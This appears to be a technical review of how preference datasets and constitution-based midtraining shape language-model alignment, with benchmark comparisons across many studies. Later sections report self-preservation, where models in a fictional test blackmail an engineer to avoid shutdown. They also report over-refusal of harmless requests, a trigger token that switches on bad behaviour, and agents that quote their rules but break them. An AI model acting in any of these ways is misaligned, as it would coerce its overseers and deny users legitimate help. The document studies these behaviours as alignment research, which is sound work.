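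Different models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favored. By the same measure, a single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time, so part of the disagreement between models is ordinary inconsistency.

Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had failed. This raised agreement between the judge and the vote to 78%, but the judge's accuracy in reproducing the original labels rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Guessing would get 50%, and even the improved principles leave about a third of the labels unexplained.

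A recovered list is therefore best used in an audit as a source of suspicions to check. If it contains a rule favoring bullet points, the next step is to count how often the chosen answer has more bullet points than the rejected one. This count requires no judge model, and anyone with the dataset can repeat it.

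## Which choices in making preference pairs change the trained model

Public preference datasets usually differ in their prompts, answers, judge and size at once, so if training on one produces a better model than training on another, the result alone doesn't show why. More informative experiments change only one of these choices and keep the starting model and training settings fixed.

### Two comparisons from 2024

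Ivison and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's two kinds of rating in a larger experiment that trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback raised the model's average score the most, from 56.8 to 61.0. HH-RLHF, the best of the human-labeled datasets, raised it only to 58.1, despite having 2.6 times as many pairs. Most of the gains were in truthfulness and instruction-following, and factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset.

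The training algorithm mattered less than the data. PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average over five datasets, and by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined whether AI-labeled pairs help enough to justify the added effort. Many open models at the time were trained first on answers from GPT-3.5, then on GPT-4's judgments. The second stage might have helped only because GPT-4 was the stronger model.

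In one experiment, researchers trained several base models on the same prompts in two ways. In the first, the model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then went through DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as the judge. In the second, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts. Imitating GPT-4 did as well or better on AlpacaEval for every base model, even though GPT-4 had both labeled the DPO pairs and scored the test. DPO added little when GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the imitation stage. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

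AlpacaEval is a narrow test, but anyone with a strong teacher model should compare their preference training with simply imitating the teacher.

### Prompts

Ivison and colleagues also trained Tülu 2 on parts of UltraFeedback, each with prompts from a single source.

| Source of prompts | Pairs | Average score | Category where it beat or tied the other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 20,939 | 58.9 | Truthfulness |
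| UltraChat | 9,929 | 58.6 | Reasoning, coding |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 58.1 | Factual knowledge, coding |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 57.9 | Instruction-following |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 57.8 | Safety |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 56.7 | None |

The sizes differ, so the averages are not a fair ranking. But different prompts clearly helped with different skills, which is a good reason to mix sources.

The experiment also gives evidence about whether the TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback inflate truthfulness scores. Training on only the 811 pairs with those questions slightly lowered the score, from 56.6 to 55.7, although that may be too few pairs to show what contamination can do. The large gain with the full dataset came from a version that excluded those questions, so contamination does not explain most of the gain.

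*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to choose individual prompts. Each run trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, a newer model from the Allen Institute, with DPO on 30,000 pairs. Five models answered each prompt, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 9. Prompts whose scores had a variance of at most 1.5 produced the best model. It scored 2.2 points higher on average than a model trained on prompts that two large models had rated as top quality.

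He et al. think prompts with low score variance teach finer distinctions. A simpler explanation may be that the variance limit removes pairs whose scores differ by four points or more, which they separately found worked badly. With five scores per prompt, a variance of 1.5 or less rules out gaps that wide.

### The models that write the answers

The strength of the models that write the answers seems to matter little. Ivison and colleagues made three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using answers from only its strongest, middle or weakest models. The trained models' average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

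Sharma and colleagues swapped preference data between Mistral 7B and Llama 7B. Mistral won 71.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons after training on pairs built for it, and 68.5% after training on pairs built for Llama. Llama won 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither difference is clear.

Including some answers from the model being trained may matter more. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated UltraFeedback pipeline that uses a newer pool of models and adds pairs with one answer from the Tülu model and one from a different model.

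Results from He et al. support this design. Pairing one of the model's own answers with answers from other models scored 1.38 points higher than using only other models' answers, and 2.56 points higher than using only its own. Some later versions of UltraFeedback are entirely on-policy. They keep the prompts, sample new answers from the model to be trained, and use a reward model to pick the best and worst. The SimPO paper, which introduced a variant of DPO, trained models on data of this kind. Adding some answers from other models to such data might help, though the evidence from He et al. comes mainly from one starting model.

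Mixing the two sources works only if the preferred answer can come from either one. He et al. kept the same mix but changed whether the model's own answers were chosen or rejected. The last row gives the scores before any DPO.

| Chosen and rejected answers | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own answer always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
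| Own answer always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| No DPO | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |

In the third result, the model ended up about one point below where it started, with all of the loss on LiveBench. The paper calls this a "catastrophic alignment collapse", which is too strong, but DPO did miss almost all of the improvement that the same kinds of answers could have produced.

When an answer's source always predicts whether it is labeled chosen or rejected, the model can lower its loss by learning to tell the sources apart. Open Character Training has the same risk, though its extra loss term for the chosen answers may reduce it.

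### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from a pair of answers even if it could write something better than both, as long as one answer is reliably better than the other. The "delta" is the difference in quality between them.

Their simplest experiment counts bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 of them per answer before training.

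| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation reduced the number of headings the model used towards three. DPO trained it to use more, and it went far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. This is good evidence for the idea, but it also shows the risk of training on pairs whose answers differ in style.

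The same thing can happen with correctness. Suppose a model solves 75% of some problems, and two smaller models solve 60% and 40%. If the model imitates the better of the two, 40% of its training answers are wrong, compared with 25% of its own answers.

Suppose each pair contains one answer from each small model, and the better model's answer is always marked as chosen. The better model is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, only the chosen answer is right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and only the rejected answer is right in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In the other 48%, both are right or both are wrong, so the pair doesn't favor correct or incorrect answers. Pairs that favor the right answer therefore outnumber those that favor the wrong one, so DPO can move the trained model towards correct answers even though it is already more accurate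 than both small models.

Geng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on a cheaper version of Tülu 3's own preference data. The original data cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgments and includes answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more. The cheaper version used the same prompts, but Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge.

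| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

The small lead over Tülu 3's pairs comes from AlpacaEval. Without that test, both average 66.1. The method also matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

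DPO on answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen helped more than imitating answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. Different starting points explain much of the apparent conflict with Sharma and colleagues, who found imitation of a strong model hard to beat. Tülu's SFT model had already been trained to imitate answers from GPT-4o and other strong sources, while Sharma and colleagues started from base models with no chat training.

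*Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute's next family of models, uses the method with a much wider size gap. Qwen3 32B writes the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected ones. The team first tried to modernize the UltraFeedback-style pipeline with a newer judge and newer models, but this did not help and even did harm. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the team combined the size-based pairs with judged pairs selected with the gap between answers in mind, and found that the two types of pairs complemented each other.

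### When style predicts the label

Pairs from two fixed models can teach style more strongly than correctness, as the heading experiment suggests. Suppose the 60% model in the example uses headings in 80% of its answers and the 40% model in 20%. Picking the answer with headings, and tossing a coin when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. Picking the correct answer, with the same rule for ties, does so only 60% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss more by teaching headings than by teaching mathematics.

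Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove this for any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

- $\text{Acc}_f$ is how often feature $f$ alone identifies the chosen answer.
- $p_c$ is the share of the chosen model's answers that have the feature.
- $p_r$ is the same share for the rejected model.

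More data from the same two models does not shrink the gap. If many models write the answers and a judge picks the winner on quality, a model with a given habit wins some comparisons and loses others, so the habit predicts the label less well.

In one comparison, OLMo 2 1B was trained on two kinds of preference data with the same prompts. The original data, made with many models and a judge, raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs of models changed that average by a mean of −0.14 points. Six other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all improved on average with the original data. With data that preferred Qwen3 4B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's, three of the six got worse and the rest gained little or nothing.

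The shortcuts were easy to find. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 4B pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, but in only 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias, yet training on them also gave poor results. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems.

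The original data uses more models than the single pairs, and it also uses a judge. To test the effect of more models alone, Curci and colleagues also used nine models without a judge, ranking them by their benchmark scores. This raised the average gain for three of the four models they trained, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B, but the gain stayed well below that from the judged data.

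These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues. Curci and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the same pair as in *Olmo 3*, but not Geng's best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. They also mostly trained smaller models or ones that had already had full chat training. Training OLMo 2 1B on Geng's best pair would be an obvious next test. Until someone runs it, a builder using only two models should at least check whether length or formatting predicts the label.

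### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, using the same prompts throughout. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Trained models were better when the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers was larger, up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers stopped mattering much once those answers were about as good as the starting model's own.

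There were two exceptions. Pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion one made Tülu worse than it was before DPO. Both answers in those pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and training lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behavior.

He and colleagues reached different conclusions on both points. On their scale of 0 to 9, a gap of 2 or 3 points worked best, beating a gap of 1 by 1.29 points on average and a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. The quality of the chosen answer also mattered, with pairs where it scored at least 8 beating pairs where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

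Geng and colleagues compared whole datasets by their average gap, and each dataset contains pairs with both wide and narrow gaps. He and colleagues sorted individual pairs, so their groups also contained different prompts. If the best of several answers scores only 6, the prompt may be unclear or too hard for all the models. Part of the 9.35 points could therefore come from better prompts. Dropping pairs in which both answers are bad is safe, but paying for much stronger models to write the chosen answers may not be worthwhile.

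### The judge and its instructions

Swapping one capable judge for another has made little difference. When Geng and colleagues relabeled their best dataset with GPT-4o, the new labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and the model trained on them averaged 62.9 instead of 63.4. According to He and colleagues, the Tülu 3 team also found little variation between judge models.

The type of judge can matter more. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on data from Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to write a score, beat one trained on data from a specialized reward model by 1.4 points. Yet the reward model scored higher on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2 (94.3 against 84.0). Ivison and colleagues found a similar mismatch with PPO. A reward model trained on more varied data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for one trained on UltraFeedback alone, but the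 chatbot trained with it was slightly worse (61.6 against 62.2). A judge's benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of how good its training data will be.

Melikidze et al. found that scores calculated from the judge's probabilities do better on RewardBench 2 than the scores the judge prints. But when He et al. trained models on both kinds of score, the models trained on printed scores did better by 1.4 points.

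They also tried six prompts for the judge on the same instructions. The starting model scored 34.03.

| What the judge gets and writes | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| One answer, score only | 43.45 |
| Two answers, scores only | 41.47 |
| Two answers, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
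| Two answers, with task-specific guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest prompt did best, and model-written guidelines for each type of task lowered the score by 0.9. That is a reason to worry about giving a judge a long constitution. But all six prompts helped a lot, and the benchmarks measured general ability, not whether the model had learned to follow the guidelines, so a judge would get no credit for applying a privacy rule perfectly.

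Some newer pipelines write a separate rubric or checklist for each prompt. For a request for three novels by an obscure writer, the checklist could have one item for whether the answer names three and another for whether they all exist. UltraFeedback's four fixed aspects are less precise, but its ratings are easier to audit because the aspects mean the same thing for every prompt. The result from He and colleagues is only indirect evidence against checklists, because their guidelines covered types of task, not individual prompts, and they tested them only with two answers at a time. A fair test would score the same answers one at a time, once with the four aspects and once with a checklist for each prompt, and train a model on each set of labels.

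### The number of pairs

Adding preference pairs improves the trained model, but improving the quality of the pairs helps more. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, training Tülu 2 on the 9,270 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer raised its average score to 58.0, while HH-RLHF, with 17 times as many pairs, raised it to 58.1. Sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs that differed only in the strength of the models that wrote the answers gave average scores of 57.3 to 58.1. All 60,908 pairs gave 61.0, although the full set also had more varied answers.

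He et al. added their improvements one at a time, using 14,000 pairs. The average rose from 40.37 to 42.15 with the simplest judge prompt, then to 44.61 with better-chosen answers and 45.68 with low-variance prompts. With 30,000 pairs, the simplest judge prompt had reached 43.45. If the two experiments are otherwise comparable, careful selection raised the average more than doubling the data did. *Olmo 3* found that stopping DPO early was important, so it treats the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

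*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared five open datasets on eight models with the same training settings. Tülu 3's pairs did best on every model. They raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's score across 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback's raised it to 51.4. But Tülu 3's dataset is more than four times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that its pairs are individually better.

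Djuhera and colleagues then combined pairs from the five datasets into UltraMix. They kept pairs that had well-written prompts and whose labels matched an independent reward model's ranking. In four of the datasets, only 70% to 80% of the labels matched. The first version had 170,000 pairs and beat Tülu 3's dataset by only 0.2 points on Llama. The final version has 190,000 pairs, about 30% fewer than Tülu 3's, and reached a score of 56.0.

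The paper attributes the last 0.7 points to 3,000 added examples of information-seeking and reasoning, but its own figures don't fit this. Mathematics fell from 22.1% of 187,000 pairs to 19.6% of 190,000, a loss of about 4,000 pairs. Either the percentages are wrong or the last step changed more than the paper describes. The additions also targeted benchmarks where the first version was weak, so the final scores probably overstate how well the recipe would do on new tests.

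### Chat quality is not adherence to principles

Almost all of these gains are in chat, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Sharma et al. used only AlpacaEval, and neither He et al. nor Djuhera et al. included a safety benchmark. When researchers measured safety, it sometimes moved in the opposite direction from chat quality.

The clearest case is training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on votes from 2024, its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.7, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Training on UltraFeedback left safety almost unchanged at 91.9, and training on HH-RLHF raised it to 93.1. PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety on average, but that difference came entirely from an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes, where safety fell less with PPO.

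Olmo 3's chat models show a milder version of the same conflict. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7, but its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. This happened even though about a tenth of the prompts in the preference data came from safety datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on AlpacaEval without a drop in its safety score.

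The size rule is particularly weak for constitutional data because a larger model, though usually better at mathematics, is not necessarily more honest or more careful with private information. For principles about honesty and privacy, it would be safer to have one model write both answers and be given the constitution only for the chosen one, as in the control suggested for Open Character Training. The check on length and formatting would still be necessary.

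## Training on documents about a constitution

An example answer or preference pair shows a model how to handle one request. A document can also explain a principle, give reasons for it and describe an AI applying it in situations that no training example covers. In the pipelines that spread in 2026, a model is given a constitution and writes thousands of stories, articles and reports about an AI that follows it. An open-weight model then trains on these documents the same way it trained on web pages, usually before instruction tuning.

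Developers can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation a model will encounter. They hope that after training on enough documents about a character, a model will adopt the whole character from a limited set of demonstrations.

### Anthropic's results

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used this method on Claude. One test is a fictional scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. Those models' safety training had consisted mostly of chat, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in other settings the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably in part from science fiction.

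Researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not designed to reduce blackmail. When they rewrote the documents as chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values, the model learned less about the constitution.

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that training targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same behavior that the documents described. Claude's weights are also closed, so outsiders can only test the method on other models.

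### How a pipeline makes one document

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* prints the prompts for its whole pipeline. The study takes place in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a charter, which plays the part of a constitution. One rule is that a crew's skill rating must be at least as high as the voyage's difficulty. The pipeline turns this rule into a document in six steps:

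1. The researchers divide the charter into 12 topics, one of which is the skill rule.
2. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, receives the topic, a setting and a document type, and replies with a title, an audience and a one-sentence summary. In the printed example, the document is an incident report on the grounding of a ship called the Merrow.
3. One of four models receives this plan and the full charter, and writes about 550 words. It has to show the rule at work without copying its wording.
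4. The same model criticises the draft and rewrites it from scratch.
5. GPT-5.6 Terra judges the new version on five points, such as whether it states the rule correctly and whether it invents other grounds for choosing a crew. The document has to pass on all five.
6. The researchers mix the accepted documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, which helps the model keep its general abilities, and train on the mixture for four passes.

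The researchers combined 36 settings with 68 document types to keep the documents varied. About 81% of the documents in the main corpora passed the judge and the automatic checks for copied text and near-duplicates.

They also wrote documents about a rival rule, maximising profit. According to the paper, both corpora share one set of plans, and the planning model was given neither rule. But the printed planning prompt contains the skill rule and mentions the charter, so at least that prompt was not neutral.

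The pipeline in *Constitutional adapters* starts from sections of Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 5 extracts principles, invents scenarios that put pressure on them, and writes either a story or a conversation in which a user asks for difficult advice. For the conversations, a new instance rewrites the user's request to be more realistic, and the model answers again with the relevant section in its prompt. About 18,000 documents, totaling 45 million tokens, remained after scoring and filtering.

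Rewriting seems to be the step most worth paying for. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite for a dataset of advice conversations, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19%. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which applied the method to Gemini 3 Flash, recommends saving the most expensive model for rewriting.

Google DeepMind also found faults that showed up only across many documents. In many of its early documents, a character criticised Gemini and then suddenly realised that Gemini was right. Its chat data had so many examples of asking for clarification that the model learned to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team then had a model read batches of examples, list recurring patterns and count how often each appeared in a larger sample. Anyone building such a corpus could do the same before training.

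### Rules with and without reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues published a version of the method in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also in 2026. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. In a small test, one set of documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability and another linked it to America. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to favor cream cheese and checked whether it would favor affordable or American things more generally, depending on which documents it had trained on.

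Their larger test measured how often a model misbehaved as an agent, in scenarios like the blackmail one. The fine-tuning data contained about 10,000 answers that followed the spec and included reasoning.

| Model | No added training | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The team behind the stress test ran the released models again and got similar rates, so there is good evidence for this result.

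Li and colleagues also compared teaching behaviors alone with teaching the reasons behind them. According to Google DeepMind's summary, giving reasons can improve how well the behavior generalizes. The cream cheese test suggests that reasons help because they resolve an ambiguity in the fine-tuning examples. Favoring cream cheese is consistent with both reasons, so the model can learn which one applies only from the documents.

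Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in chat data. They trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined a chance to misbehave, and its misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using an extra instruction that led Claude to also discuss its values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on those transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. Claude behaved well in both sets, so the discussion of values probably caused the difference, though the instruction may also have improved the answers in other ways.

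The cream cheese result has proved harder to repeat. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reran it on six models and looked for an effect that appears only when documents and fine-tuning are combined:

$$I = T_{11} - T_{01} - T_{10} + T_{00}$$

- $T$ is how strongly the model shows the trait, such as favoring American things.
- The first index is 1 if the model read the documents and 0 if it did not.
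- The second index is 1 if the model had the cream cheese fine-tuning and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the trait appears in 20% of answers with neither kind of training, 30% with documents alone, 25% with fine-tuning alone and 60% with both. Then $I$ is 60 − 25 − 30 + 20 = 25 percentage points. Without this correction, a model that became more pro-American just from being trained on pro-American documents would count as a success.

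Of the 12 combinations of model and trait, six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. The Llama model gained 16 points for America but none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo gained 20 points for affordability and almost none for America. The researchers had to reconstruct parts of the experiment, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

### Separating the constitution from the extra training

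A fair test of this training needs a control model trained on other text. Cho, Tice and colleagues released such controls with their 2026 study of constitutional midtraining. DesCho AI Safety's Hugging Face collection, *Constitutional Midtraining*, contains two control versions of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, a dataset of 2.35 million rows and a set of conversations for instruction tuning. Judging by their names, both control models were midtrained only on ordinary pretraining text, and one was also instruction-tuned.

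The collection lists no models trained on the constitution, so others would have to train their own. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* summarises the study's results as positive in several settings, but weaker when a model had to resist active pressure or faced a conflict after SFT.

*Constitutional adapters* used documents based on a handbook about careful work as a stricter control. The researchers trained small adapters on each corpus and tested them mainly on Qwen3.5-4B. Although the handbook had no ethical content, the control adapters made the model easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Comparing only with the original model would therefore have understated the constitution's contribution.

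The researchers then subtracted the control adapter's weights from those of the constitutional adapter. Against multi-turn attacks, the constitutional adapter raised the defense rate by about 15 percentage points and the subtracted version raised it by about 30. The subtracted versions also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests and did worse at coding and tool use.

Part of the added defense may come from the handbook. If reading about careful work makes a model more eager to complete any task it gets, subtracting that effect makes the model more reluctant in general. A second control about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help check this.

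### When 2% of the later examples conflict

The main experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested how well a motive from the documents survives later training. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. The largest run used 1 billion tokens of charter documents, counting repeats. Control models were trained only on ordinary text.

After basic instruction tuning, the researchers trained each model on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous examples, the crew the charter required was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive was right. They then tested the models on cases where the crew the charter required cost more, about 1.5 times as much on average. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter.

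| Example assignments | Control | 190 million tokens of charter documents | 1 billion tokens of charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 37% | 90% | 89% |
| 2% favor profit, the rest ambiguous | 5% | 13% | 17% |
| 2% favor the charter, the rest ambiguous | 77% | 92% | 94% |
| All favor the charter | 98% | 98% | 99% |

The documents had a large effect when all the examples were ambiguous. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favored profit, the rate fell from 90% to 13%, and using about five times as many document tokens raised it only to 17%. The effect also nearly disappeared in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and the documents never influenced the 4-billion-parameter model.

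The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The 164 examples are each 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so they total at least 49,200 tokens, and 45,000 is too low. 80,000 fits a single pass through the examples, at about 490 tokens each, and 180,000 roughly fits the two passes made in training.

The 190 million document tokens also count four passes through 47.5 million tokens. A single pass through the documents has about 600 times as many tokens as a single pass through the conflicting data.

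The reversal is less strange than that ratio makes it sound, because only the 164 conflicting examples showed which motive to follow. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the charter. Ambiguous examples leave those odds unchanged. If each conflicting example is twice as likely under the profit motive, four of them reduce the odds to 9 to 16, which already favors profit.

A further experiment is stronger evidence that the motive was fragile. In it, 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favored the charter and 10% favored profit. Most of the benefit of the documents disappeared, whereas for the same learner the two kinds of evidence would cancel out and the charter would stay ahead. Seeing both choices may have taught the model that either was acceptable.

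The paper overstates one result when it says that making 2% of the examples conflicting reversed the preference in both directions. After 2% of its examples favored the charter, the GLM model trained on documents about profit still chose profit more often than it followed the charter (46% of the time versus 38%).

### Rules that the examples never demonstrate

Another experiment tested whether a model would apply rules it had only read about. All the assignment examples now favored the charter, but two of its seven rules for choosing a crew never decided the answer. In tests where those two rules did decide it, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma followed it 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control.

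Even these gains depended partly on demonstrations. About half of the documents worked through a specific case, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions. In a separate test with ambiguous examples, they removed the worked cases for every rule, and the share of the time that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma followed the charter fell from 65% to 37%. The control followed it 22% of the time.

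The researchers found a related problem with "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about all eight, then on examples that used only four. The model had learned the other four rules from the documents, since a control model almost never used them, but training on 1,024 examples reduced its use of them from 75% to 50%.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model trained on the charter documents led the control by only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

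These experiments are simple and mostly use one training run per condition, so small differences in their results mean little. But the fall from 90% to 13% is much too large to dismiss, and the same pattern appeared in three model sizes.

### Why the findings differ

Documents about a constitution tend to help when later training supports them or is consistent with more than one motive. Their effect often fades during unrelated training and weakens sharply when later examples contradict them.

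In the favorable results from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues, later training demonstrated or rewarded the intended behavior. Google DeepMind combined documents with chats that showed the same traits, and the documents further improved results on most of its safety tests. Its early models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

In the stress test's reproduction of Li and colleagues' setup with Qwen2.5-32B, the model misbehaved in 6% of cases when all the fine-tuning answers followed the spec. Reversing 2% of the answers to conflict with the spec raised this to 31%, still well below the 65% for a model not trained on the documents. The documents protected this model better than they protected GLM-4.5-Air, probably because the other 98% of the examples supported the spec instead of being ambiguous. When 20% of the answers were reversed, the rate was 67%,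 no better than before any of this training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied how unrelated later training affects what a model learned from documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant training tokens as the questions and answers, which favored the documents in the comparison.

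*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Models trained on text about well-behaved AIs kept the benefits after both SFT and DPO. Adding such text only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same study's documents to train a model similar to o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, and another on the same number about AIs making bad choices. Both then received reasoning training on mathematics, coding and related questions, but no safety training.

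The two versions still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic chat tests, they usually scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than a model trained on neither set. The three models did not clearly differ on agent tasks. The documents were fictional scenarios and did not explain a constitution, so these results are weak evidence about constitutional documents. They are better evidence that long training on other skills can outweigh the effect of training on documents about AIs.

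Training a model on documents that explain bad examples in advance can sometimes limit the damage from those examples. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token for a special research mode. Their documents described AIs that behave badly in this mode and normally elsewhere. They then trained the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron on harmful advice, with the token in its system prompt.

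On tests without the token and outside the topics of that advice, the model misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a control that had the same system prompts but had not been trained on the documents. The result did not replicate reliably in the 30- and 550-billion-parameter versions. A simpler method, telling the model during fine-tuning that it deliberately gives harmful advice, worked at least as well.

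Someone using these documents should therefore check the later training data for even a few examples that contradict the constitution. Talking to the finished model may not reveal the problem. The GLM-4.5-Air model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew its rules about equally well, and in conversation they preferred following rules to making a profit at about the same rate.

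## Testing and releasing a replication

If a team runs a constitutional pipeline on an open-weight model and the trained model answers only 10% of harmful requests, that result alone doesn't show that the constitution worked. The model might have refused most of those requests before training, or any other safety data might have had the same effect.

### Four comparisons

A convincing test includes at least four comparison models, all given the same prompts as the replication.

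| Comparison | What it means if this model does as well |
|---|---|
| The model before constitutional training | The training added nothing |
| The same training without the constitutional data | The extra fine-tuning or the ordinary chat data caused the change |
| The same amount of other safety data | Any safety examples would have worked |
| The original model with the constitution in its prompt | Training was unnecessary wherever the developer controls the prompt |

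The first comparison matters most for principles that a model already follows. The model in *It's Just a Small Weapon* was already fairly honest and harmless, so the effect of training on those principles was hard to see. The constitution therefore also included arbitrary rules, such as preferring six listed cheeses, which make it easier to see how strongly the model follows the constitution. Anyone replicating a pipeline could add a similar harmless rule for the same purpose.

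In the second comparison, the control should train on as much text as the replication, as the controls in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* did.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* gives a good example of the third comparison. It uses a constitution for a "virtuous" agent that relies on its own judgment, one for a "subordinate" agent that defers to humans, and a generic list based on Anthropic's 2022 principles. The researchers took a model trained on the generic list and trained it further on data from each constitution. More generic data did not significantly change how often the model endorsed statements about, for example, wanting more power. Virtuous data raised the rate and subordinate data lowered it, so the constitution's content made a difference.

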